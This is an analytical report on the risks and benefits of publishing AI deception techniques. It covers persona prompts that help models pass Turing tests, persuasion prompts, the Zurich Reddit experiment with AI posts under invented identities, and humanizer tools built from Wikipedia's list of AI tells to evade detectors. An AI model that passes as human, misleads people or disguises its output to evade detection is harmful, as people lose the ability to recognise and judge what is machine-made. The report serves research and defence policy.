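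Evidence that the procedures work is encouraging but indirect. In the alleged $129 million fraud, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same method. In the New York case, a second check seems to have caught what one employee missed, although Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't explain why the back office intervened.

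National figures are consistent with this. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, reports that losses from chief-executive fraud, invoice scams and impersonation scams fell to record lows in 2025. Voice cloning had become cheaper and better by then, so at least some defences still worked. But UK Finance credits the industry's overall investment in fraud prevention, and its figures don't measure how much call-backs contributed.

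Fraudsters may also have switched to other scams. Total British losses from payments that victims authorised themselves rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, driven by investment scams, according to Payment Expert (2026). A call-back is much less useful against these, because the victim often has no earlier relationship with the bogus firm and the only number to ring is the one the fraudster supplied.

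Even in a payment fraud, calling back to verify a request works only if the number comes from a source the fraudster does not control. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes criminals who take over a person's social media account before calling the family. A relative who calls back through that account reaches the scammer, who answers in the cloned voice. Ashraf predicts that attackers will intercept verification calls more often as such calls become more common, but has not yet tested this.

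Fraudsters also work to stop the employee from checking. In January 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference with fake versions of familiar colleagues. Ashraf found no record that the worker tried to verify the request by another route, and argues that breaking off the meeting to do so would have seemed unprofessional. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (Association for Financial Professionals, 2026) likewise describes fraudsters exploiting small breakdowns in verification. A written procedure helps only if staff can delay a payment requested by their boss without fear, even when the request turns out to be genuine.

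Teaching millions of people a procedure takes longer than sending out a patch, but a central service can make it easier. In Britain, people who get a suspicious call from someone claiming to be their bank can dial 159 to reach the bank's real customer service line, according to Which?'s *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments*. Families can also set up their own checks. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* said her family agreed on code words to identify real emergency calls after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake one.

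These defences weaken the pessimistic conclusion about voice fraud, but they give little reason to publish the cloning guide. A finance department needs to know that callers can imitate its chief executive and that staff must call back to check, but it does not need the settings that improve the imitation. The argument is different for researchers who test detectors, because they may need working examples of the fakes.

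### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a guide would appear elsewhere within weeks anyway. They count what attackers would discover for themselves but exclude what other researchers would publish. Authors should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten research groups each know how to make a cloned voice more convincing. Each can truthfully say that staying silent would achieve nothing, because the other nine are about to publish. If all ten reason this way, all ten publish, and fraudsters get a method that the groups could have kept from them by all staying silent.

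The same reasoning applies to a series of small papers. Research often advances so gradually that no single step looks dangerous, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the *slow drip problem*. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to judge the line of work a paper belongs to. For example, critics of OpenAI's caution over its text generator GPT-2 said the model was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to remove that limitation.

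A rule meant for the whole field may fail because some groups may not follow it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the *defector problem*. If nine of ten groups withhold a method and the tenth publishes it, fraudsters get it anyway. The nine have given up credit for their work, and may have kept useful information from defenders who would have trusted them more than the tenth. An author who expects this and still stays silent is following a rule designed for a more cooperative field. It also seems odd to consider that criminals might discover a method independently but ignore that other researchers might, since the victim loses the same money either way.

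Shevlane and Dafoe's exclusion makes most sense if researchers can influence one another but criminals cannot be persuaded. Some people have to follow a norm before everyone does. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that even if some people defect, restraint could still reduce harm substantially if it slows the spread of misuse, because defenders can use the extra time.

The argument that "someone else will publish it" is stronger or weaker depending on who the other publishers are. A few laboratories whose staff meet at the same conferences can agree on a rule and notice when somebody breaks it, but the scattered members of online jailbreak communities cannot. If a hobbyist could find a prompt in an evening, someone else will almost certainly publish it, and the author's restraint matters only if their version works better or would reach more people.

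One release option that Ovadya and Whittlestone list would soften the conflict by letting an author withhold a method until a particular event occurs, such as another group publishing it. Every group could follow that rule at once, and none would keep a method secret after secrecy had stopped protecting anyone. Its weakness is that the least careful group would determine when all the others publish.

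## How much a published prompt adds to a deceiver's success

Jones and Bergen's persona prompt doubled the rate at which GPT-4.5 passed for human, compared with a bare instruction. Publishing such a prompt may help fraudsters less than that, because they have other options besides a bare instruction.

The *technique effect* is how much more often a model misleads people with a technique than without it. This effect can be large even when publication has no marginal uplift, for example because every deceiver already has an equally effective prompt.

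Researchers can measure a prompt's effect by running a model with and without it. Uplift, the amount that publishing the prompt adds to deceivers' success, is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how well deceivers would have done if the author hadn't published it.

### A Turing test with and without the persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) gives the full results of an experiment that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025. They pre-registered it, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The 284 participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human a judge had to recognise.

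The analysis covers 1,023 games, which lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages. A chatbot's *win rate* is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human, so random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

Every language model received at least a plain prompt, which told it to convince the judge that it was human and gave it the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt also asked the model to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen printed both prompts in the paper's appendix.

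| Model and judges | Win rate, plain prompt | Win rate, persona prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates | 27.7% | 69.2% | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5, Prolific | 42.1% | 75.5% | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, undergraduates | 26.4% | 45.4% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Prolific | 47.1% | 64.7% | 17.6 |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, a technique effect of 37 percentage points. The same persona raised the win rate of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, by only about half as much. A technique effect measured on one model may therefore be much smaller on another.

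The 36% win rate with the plain prompt includes a good deal of bad guessing by judges, since even the two weakest systems won more than a fifth of their games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt won 21%. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study, then compared the best of the five with a deliberately minimal instruction. This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether a model can pass the test, but it probably overstates what publication adds, because a fraudster can also try five prompts and keep the best.

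### From technique effect to uplift

A simple formula turns the technique effect into an estimate of uplift:

uplift per attempt = (success with the published prompt − success the deceiver would reach alone) × share of deceivers who adopt it

This estimate assumes that one deceiver in ten adopts the published prompt, that deceivers working alone would do no better than the plain prompt, and, for now, that the win rate equals the success rate. Each adopter then gains 73 − 36 = 37 points. Averaged over all deceivers, the gain is 3.7 points, or 37 more successes in every 1,000 attempts.

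If deceivers who experiment for themselves reach 65%, each adopter gains only eight points, and the uplift falls to 0.8 points, or eight more successes in 1,000. Both the 65% and the one-in-ten adoption rate are assumptions, because nobody has measured either. Adoption matters as much as the baseline. If half of all deceivers used the prompt, the uplift would be 18.5 points with the earlier baseline and 4 points with the 65% one. Adoption can rise quickly when a product includes the prompt, as Hermes Agent does with Humanizer.

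The formula treats all deceivers alike, although those who copy a prompt are likely to be less skilled. An average success rate of 65% could mean that a tenth of deceivers succeed 36% of the time and the rest about 68%. If the weak tenth adopt the prompt, the uplift is again 3.7 points, even though the average deceiver is skilled. The uplift therefore depends on the adopters' own baseline success rate, not the average for all deceivers.

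Publishing a prompt may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried to deceive anyone, and the formula leaves them out. Suppose these newcomers add 20 attempts for every 1,000 existing ones. At a 73% win rate, they would succeed about 15 times, more than the eight extra successes under the skilled baseline. Ovadya and Whittlestone's warning about easy-to-use tools mostly concerns these newcomers. The effect may be smaller for a prompt, since anyone who can paste one into a chatbot can already ask the chatbot to act like a person.

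### What newer models do without help

Jones and Bergen's comments give mixed evidence on how well a deceiver would do without a published prompt. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans, which suggests that many people could write a working prompt. But Bergen doubted that the models can work out for themselves what looks human. If he was right, a deceiver who left that to the model would have done badly in 2025.

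Better prompts also helped older models less. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of real people, reviews earlier tests, including a public online one in which GPT-4 with the best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games. In a later controlled test, where each judge spoke to only one partner, judges took GPT-4 with a persona for human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. If a persona helps much only once a model is good enough, an even better model might not need one supplied in a prompt.

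The closest test of this comes from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the experiment to GPT-5.2 in a few plain sentences and asked it to propose a prompt, instead of writing a character for it themselves. They used its prompt with one addition. A lone deceiver with no skill could do roughly the same. They expected the model to fail because the chats were in Finnish, and models have seen less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs markedly from formal Finnish.

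The model passed. In 36 games, 17 judges finally picked the human, 16 picked the model, and three were too unsure to count either way. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as proof of a human writer. They did so in 23 rounds of questions and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

Among the judges who gave a definite verdict, the model won about 48% of the time. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 65%, which includes both baselines used above. The researchers' one addition to the prompt also helped the model. On each turn they told it how long the human's answer was, so that length would not give it away. A fraudster would not have this help, because there would be no human answer to match.

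Even with those reservations, the experiment weakens the argument that a published prompt supplies missing skill. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified what it would take to appear human. It may have drawn on earlier publications, since Jones and Bergen's prompt had been online since 2025 and the character GPT-5.2 proposed resembled theirs. If so, publishing the prompt did raise what a deceiver can achieve alone, but no author can now undo that effect. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), a paper about language models, has since reprinted both of Jones and Bergen's prompts.

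Jones and Bergen also ran a replication with games extended to 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games and Llama won 56% of 151. The prompt still worked on a model that did not exist when they wrote it, although GPT-5 won less often than GPT-4.5 had among Prolific judges. The longer games may explain some of that gap. Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-5 without the persona, so it is unclear whether it still needed one.

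The closest comparison for newer models is therefore 59% for GPT-5 with the published prompt against 48% for GPT-5.2 with its own prompt. That is a gain of 11 points for each deceiver who adopts the published prompt, or about one point on average if one in ten do. The two tests used different languages, judges and game lengths, and the Finnish test's margin of error is larger than the gap. In November 2026, *Who are you?* described success in the Turing test as "strongly prompt-dependent", but it was summarising Jones and Bergen's results for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Testing a current model with the plain prompt, the published persona and its own prompt, before the same judges, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

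### Why a win rate is not a fraud rate

The calculation so far has counted winning a Turing test as a successful deception, but a fraudster has a different goal. A judge in the test knows that one of the two partners is a machine and looks for it throughout, while someone who answers a message from a supposed recruiter usually doesn't suspect one. Even people who are looking for a machine often miss it. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot playing a character. When the partner was a chatbot, players identified it only 60% of the time.

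People who are not looking for a chatbot are probably worse at spotting one than judges in a test, so a chatbot with a bare instruction may already fool most of them. A persona prompt would then add less than it does in a test. The prompt may matter more when a stranger asks for money, because the target may grow careful. Jones and Bergen suggest paying judges for correct answers to see whether higher stakes make them more accurate.

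Fraudsters also often need to impersonate a particular person. The persona prompt creates a fictional stranger, whereas the crews accused in the $129 million case imitated real chief executives. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) asked people to judge messages that a model wrote in the style of one real individual. The model could fool strangers but had a harder time fooling people who knew the individual. Shared experience can also protect a group. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

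Jones and Bergen write that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how models would perform in long social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access. One form, romance fraud, can take weeks.

Finally, a target who spots the machine may still pay, as the experiment with AI scam calls suggested.

An invented example shows how much these steps can shrink the figure. Suppose 1,000 people get a message from a fake recruiter, 100 reply, and 20 would pay a bogus registration fee if the recruiter were a person. If the recruiter is a chatbot with a bare instruction, eight of those 20 don't pay because something seems odd. With the published prompt, that falls to three. The prompt therefore adds five payments per 1,000 messages if every fraudster uses it, or one per 2,000 if one in ten does. The win rates gave 37 per 1,000 at one-in-ten adoption. One in 2,000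 is still 500 victims per million messages, and sending messages costs almost nothing, so the harm is not negligible even though the uplift per attempt is small.

### Prompts that make a model more persuasive

A chatbot that passes for a person still has to persuade its target. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used three experiments, with a combined 76,977 participants and 19 models, to test whether prompts make chatbots more persuasive. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated it again. A control group did not have this conversation.

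The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. Seven described a way of persuading, such as telling stories or pointing out that other people agree. The eighth was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The eighth prompt is a better baseline for estimating uplift than the plain prompt in the Turing test, because it is roughly what someone with no knowledge of persuasion would type.

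The most successful prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the plain instruction. Some other prompts did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values. Research on human persuasion supports both techniques, but a deceiver who used a published prompt based on either would have been slightly less persuasive than with the plain instruction.

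At one-in-ten adoption, the best prompt adds about 0.23 points per conversation on a 100-point scale. Deceivers could gain more by choosing a different model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's further training were 3.5 points apart. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Most of a propagandist's gain therefore comes from using a good model, and the published prompt adds a little more.

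The prompt changed the accuracy of the model's claims more than it changed people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample of its ratings. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten. Multiplying those averages gives roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. The prompt counts as a deception technique even though it asked for evidence, because it made the model's output more likely to mislead.

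The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. But the fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The experiment does not show whether a model that lied freely would have been more or less persuasive.

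The code and replication materials are public, and the supplement contains the full prompts. Withholding the prompts would have done little to prevent misuse, because anyone who reads that models persuade best when they pack a conversation with facts can write the prompt in one line. To keep the technique from propagandists, the researchers would have had to hide their main finding, including the warning that persuasive models become less accurate.

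The effect may also be weaker outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. Their participants, however, talked for nine minutes on average, even though they could leave with payment after two exchanges. One month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

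### An experiment on Reddit, and what withholding it achieved

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on members of r/changemyview without their knowledge. On this Reddit forum, members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written replies under invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

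The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three versions. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also saw another model's guesses about the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the writer's earlier posts. For the third version, the team trained a model on replies that had won deltas, so that it would write like a member of the forum.

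Generic AI replies earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised ones 18% and forum-style ones 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary members' replies. Personalisation added only one percentage point, well inside the margin of error, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that it helped very little. Forum members never suggested that an AI had written the replies, so a persona prompt has little suspicion to reduce on a forum like that.

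The comparison with human members is biased in the AI's favour. The system wrote 16 replies to each post and a model picked the best, whereas the human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones. The team also excluded posts that their writers later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne commentary, calls the study methodologically weak, partly because it did not control for deleted posts, other bots or the way the forum awards deltas.

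The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. The university replied that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance, and formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit's chief lawyer announced legal demands. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the researchers had then decided "on their own accord" not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

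Publishing the finished paper would probably have given deceivers almost no extra help, because little was left to withhold by then. The team closed public access to its draft, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to that instead. The draft contains the success rates and an outline of every step. The researchers had also published the prompt that guessed people's personal details, and 404 Media printed it. A deceiver who read all this would have learned that the elaborate methods did no better than giving a model the post and asking for a reply.

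The moderators opposed publication for a different reason. They feared it would encourage more unethical experiments on online communities, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Withholding the paper may have helped prevent such experiments, since researchers who expect to be unable to publish have less reason to deceive a forum. Withholding it for this reason penalizes the team for how it got its results, and would make equal sense if the results had been harmless. The dental tester avoided the problem by using only her own accounts.

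The lack of a full paper and its data mostly hurt other researchers. The claim that AI replies were up to six times as persuasive as human ones had already reached the public, but researchers cannot check how much of that figure came from the deleted posts or from the comparison with hasty replies.

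## How defenders use published techniques, and deceivers use detection guides

Defenders can use a published technique to train detection software on its output, teach people to recognise that output, or use it as evidence that an institution should change its procedures. Software and people both rely on telltale signs in the output, and anyone who publishes those signs also informs deceivers who want to remove them.

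### Training detectors on known fakes

A *detector* is a program that estimates whether a person or a machine produced a text, picture or recording. Developers usually train detectors on many human-made and machine-made examples, so they need fakes like those deceivers will use.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) made an early argument for publishing on these grounds. The researchers trained several detectors on a large supply of real news and 5,000 articles by Grover, a fake-news generator built at the University of Washington. On new articles, a version of Grover adapted for detection was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors.

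That comparison overstates Grover's advantage, because its largest version had about four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as any rival. At the rivals' size, Grover detected the strongest generator's articles with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a detector built on GPT-2. Using the same kind of model as the generator therefore added about nine percentage points, and Grover's extra size accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

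Grover's advantage came from how language models choose words. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to candidate words. If it chooses freely among them, it sometimes picks an odd word, and over a long article these oddities make the text less like human writing. If its operator excludes the unlikely words, the text reads better but contains fewer surprising words than human writing does. Suppose the operator keeps only the most likely words, which together hold 90% of the probability, and that one human word in ten falls outside that range. A human writer would then stay inside it for 100 words in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. A detector built from the same model can locate the cut-off most precisely.

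Articles were hardest to catch at an intermediate setting, which left weaker traces of both kinds. Deceivers can also generate many articles and keep only those most likely to evade detection. Zellers and colleagues found that this did not work well for long articles, possibly because the machine-written text was too far from human writing for selection to help.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" includes a test with scarce examples that is the most relevant to disclosure. A detector trained with between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model, and no other machine-written text, did no better than guessing. Adding several thousand articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%, and a full set from the largest brought it to about 92%. Access to a deception technique therefore helps detector developers, because they can use the prompt to generate as many examples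 as they need. They would get the same benefit if the technique's author sent it to them privately.

The project page for *Grover* (2019) warned that detection accuracy might fall in practice. Today's commercial detectors do very well on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and on new texts from three recent models, and neither made a mistake. But a detector that wrongly flags up to 1.5% of human texts could still get through 200 without an error. At a rate of 1.5%, a university checking 50,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 750.

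False alarms also depend on how users read the results. Both products sort texts into "human", "mixed" and "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The products rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when "mixed" results and its less confident verdicts were also counted.

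The two detectors also sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had called AI-written and 500 that it had called human. GPTZero called 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI or mixed. Estimates of how much AI text newspapers print therefore depend partly on which detector researchers use.

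AI text is easier to detect when it hasn't been altered. Commercial programs called *humanizers* rewrite it so that detectors will take it for human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects conflicting claims from detector and humanizer companies. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy and GPTZero more than 99%, while humanizer companies guarantee that their output will evade detection. All of these claims come from the companies' own marketing or benchmarks.

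*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested how well detectors could tell US federal documents from AI rewrites that had been humanized. It scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jev, a general-purpose model given a single question and no training examples, scored 0.864, while three specialised detectors scored roughly 0.64 to 0.68. Jev might therefore catch some humanized text even if nobody has published the technique behind it. But at the usual threshold it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone.

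Image detectors have more trouble with new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compared 12 detectors, some of them retrained versions of others, on images from 33 generators absent from the training data. The best score was 99.8% on an early version of Stable Diffusion but 76.4% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, where guessing would give about 50%. Higher-quality images are not always harder to detect, since one detector reached 95.2% on Google's Nano Banana Pro.

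Detectors have the same weakness with scientific figures. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), one detector recognised 95% of the fake figures from a GPT image model but under 12% of those from Google's. The detector that was most accurate on clean files fell to between 68% and 72% accuracy after the compression websites commonly apply to pictures.

These results support giving detector developers fresh output from each new generator. A photorealism guide helps them less, because they can already make pictures with the public model and the larger gaps are between generators.

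### Teaching people to recognise AI output

People untrained in spotting AI text do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions such as dating profiles and were right 50–52% of the time. It also reviews another study, in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger improvement from immediate feedback. In the study, 254 Czech speakers each read 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and chose the one they thought was human. Those told after every pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end.

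Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Readers who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, when they did worse than guessing. A teacher who is similarly overconfident could wrongly accuse a student of cheating.

The experiment probably overstates what such training would achieve elsewhere. Readers could compare two passages on the same subject, and GPT-4o was told to match the original's style but wasn't told to hide that it was an AI. Improvement within one session is also weak evidence of what readers would remember a month later.

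Milička and colleagues gave readers no list of tells. They describe an earlier experiment that gave people either written advice about tells or labelled examples with explanations, and only the examples produced a significant improvement. A list of tells may therefore be a weak way to teach people, even though a chatbot can follow one as an instruction.

Long practice helps people detect AI writing more than a short lesson does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), annotators judged sets of 60 articles, half of them AI-written. Five people with extensive experience of AI writing were highly accurate without any training, while the non-experts did about as well as chance.

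Training on faces has produced smaller gains for most people. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people, including 283 *super-recognisers*, who score far above average on face recognition tests. The training took about five minutes and covered flaws such as a misplaced tooth or an odd hairline, followed by ten practice faces with feedback. Different people took the test with and without training.

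The table compares results from the two experiments in which participants saw a human and an AI example side by side, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Participants | Task | Correct without training | Correct with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech readers (Milička and colleagues) | Pairs of texts | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary viewers (Gray and colleagues) | Pairs of faces | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers (Gray and colleagues) | Pairs of faces | 54% | 64% |

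Before training, ordinary viewers did worse than chance at telling AI faces from photographs, because the AI faces often looked more real to them. Five minutes of training removed that illusion but raised their accuracy only to about chance. This benefit depends on flaws that a better generator may not leave in its images. The faces came from StyleGAN3, and most current image generators work differently.

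Training can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, the trained group improved by 3.69 percentage points, getting better at spotting fakes but worse at recognising real faces. This might be acceptable for a moderator reviewing suspicious accounts, but it could do more harm than good for a bank clerk who mostly meets honest customers.

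Voices are harder to judge. The 22 listeners in the scam-call experiment described earlier were right less than 40% of the time, so a lesson with effects like these would raise their accuracy roughly to chance. Calling back on a known number protects them better than such a lesson.

### Giving institutions a reason to change

An institution can act on evidence that a deception works without learning how to carry it out. For example, a university that uses detector scores in disciplinary hearings could read that specialised detectors do poorly on humanized text. Even without instructions for humanizing text, it would then have good reason to stop treating a score as proof and to ask students to explain their drafts in person.

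Institutions sometimes notice AI-generated content without a published prompt to alert them. Wikipedia volunteers set up WikiProject AI Cleanup after several of them had seen unnatural writing with clear signs of AI, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Publication matters more when fakes are too good for anyone to notice, because a measurement of how often they go undetected may be the only warning. Researchers can publish that rate without the technique, provided that someone independent can repeat the measurement.

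Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles at upload, as YouTube already scanned videos for pornography, and that people review the results because the scans could flag real news. Platforms need a working detector to do that, so the proposal faces the same shortage of examples and the same false alarms.

### How Wikipedia's list of tells became a style prompt

Wikipedia editors use the WikiProject's list, "Signs of AI writing", to find suspect articles and tag them for others to check. The list also identifies faults in chatbots' writing that could be fixed.

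Siqi Chen released the Humanizer plug-in on 17 January 2026. It covers 24 patterns from Wikipedia's list of AI tells, according to *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* (Edwards, 2026, Ars Technica). *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide* (Roth, 2026, The Verge) reported that Chen made it by feeding Claude the list. Turning the detection guide into a deception technique took very little skill.

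Chen wrote on X that it was "really handy" that Wikipedia had collected the signs of AI writing, because a user could just tell a model to avoid them. Tech Brew instead described the volunteers' work as "being weaponized". Both views are fair, since the same plug-in serves writers who only want less formulaic prose and people who want to get machine-written text past an editor.

By the Monday after its release, more than 1,600 users had starred Humanizer on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Humanizer's later inclusion in Hermes Agent is probably more important. By then the plug-in had reached version 2.5.1, and Chen promised in its description that it would add "real voice" as well as remove signs of AI.

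Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) turned the list into advice for evading detection about five months before Chen did. It also noted that some brands used AI to make unrelated edits across Wikipedia to hide changes to their own pages. A patient person could have typed Humanizer's instructions by hand, but Humanizer made them more convenient to use, which is the kind of risk Ovadya and Whittlestone call a product hazard.

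The evidence on whether this kind of rewriting works comes from tests of other tools. *Humanized but Still True?* found that specialised detectors did only moderately better than guessing on humanized text. Experienced readers are harder to fool. By majority vote, the five experts misclassified only one of 300 articles, although the researchers had paraphrased or humanized some of the AI ones. The AI articles came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for current models, but it suggests that people who know AI writing well notice more than the habits a humanizer removes.

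Wikipedia has another defence because its editors care about more than style. The WikiProject's stated purpose is to deal with "unsourced, poorly-written AI-generated content", and a style prompt cannot supply a missing source. Rewriting can even introduce errors. *Humanized but Still True?*, an October 2026 comparison of 11 commercial humanizers, found that each tool changed or dropped at least one checkable detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. One open model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in fact-heavy documents, so careful deceivers can avoid most of this damage, but careless ones add errors that an editor who checks facts can find.

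Wikipedia's volunteer editors consider automatic detectors better than guessing but no substitute for human judgement, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. The volunteers' *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* also warns editors against trusting their own impressions too much, and reports that heavy chatbot users classify articles correctly about 90% of the time.

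Even 90% accuracy produces many wrong tags when AI articles are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are AI-written and an expert classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The expert will tag 45 AI articles and 95 human ones as AI-written, so about two tags in three will be wrong. Editors need further evidence, such as a citation to a book that does not exist.

How much Humanizer harms the volunteers depends on who uses it. In a hypothetical case, 100 people submit AI-written articles and the list exposes 60 of them. If ten of the 100 then adopt a perfect humanizer, the list still exposes about 54, because most contributors don't try to hide their use of AI. If half of the 100 use software that humanizes text by default, the number falls to 30. A guide can therefore remain useful after a determined deceiver has learned to beat it, but default settings could eventually make it useless.

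### Whether to hold detection methods back

Wikipedia could not easily keep a detection guide hidden from deceivers. Its defenders are volunteers, many of them anonymous, so a guide shared with all of them would soon leak. If only a few trusted editors could read it, most suspect articles would go unexamined.

Secrecy suits small groups of specialists better. A forensic examiner might discover, for example, that one company's video generator always distorts reflections in eyeglasses. Only a few laboratories would use the finding at first, and the company could remove the distortion in its next version, so keeping the finding secret would preserve the test for a while. But if the examiner tells a court that a video is fake, the other side must be able to challenge the method. An opposing expert who doesn't know what to look for cannot find out how often genuine videos show the same distortion.

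A company can keep its detection method secret and still let others use the detector. Researchers can send texts to Pangram and GPTZero and receive a classification. This allows some outside checking, and independent researchers used it to test both products on unaltered AI text and on essays from before ChatGPT. If a company refused outside access, the public would have only its advertised accuracy to rely on.

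Access to a detector also helps deceivers, who can submit a text, change it and resubmit it until it passes. Public leaderboards already score humanizers on how well they evade detectors. So hiding how a detector works slows attackers less than it might seem, unless the owner also limits how often strangers can use it.

It also leaves outsiders dependent on the vendor. The newspaper researchers used the second version of Pangram for all their results, but they warn that the examples they show may reflect newer versions. Someone trying to repeat such a study may be unable to obtain the version that produced the results. A student accused because of a detector's score may be unable to obtain it either, and has more at stake.

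A strong detector of Grover's kind is also a strong generator, so its developers could not release one without the other. They published the smaller versions but at first shared the largest only with research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers wrote that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that the team had made up the rules by itself. Zellers also considered letting researchers query the model without seeing inside it, but expected this would either fail to prevent misuse or obstruct work on defences.

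Vetting also disadvantages researchers whom the owner does not know or like, since the owner decides who may look for mistakes. An independent body could choose the testers instead, at least for detectors that courts, universities or platforms rely on.

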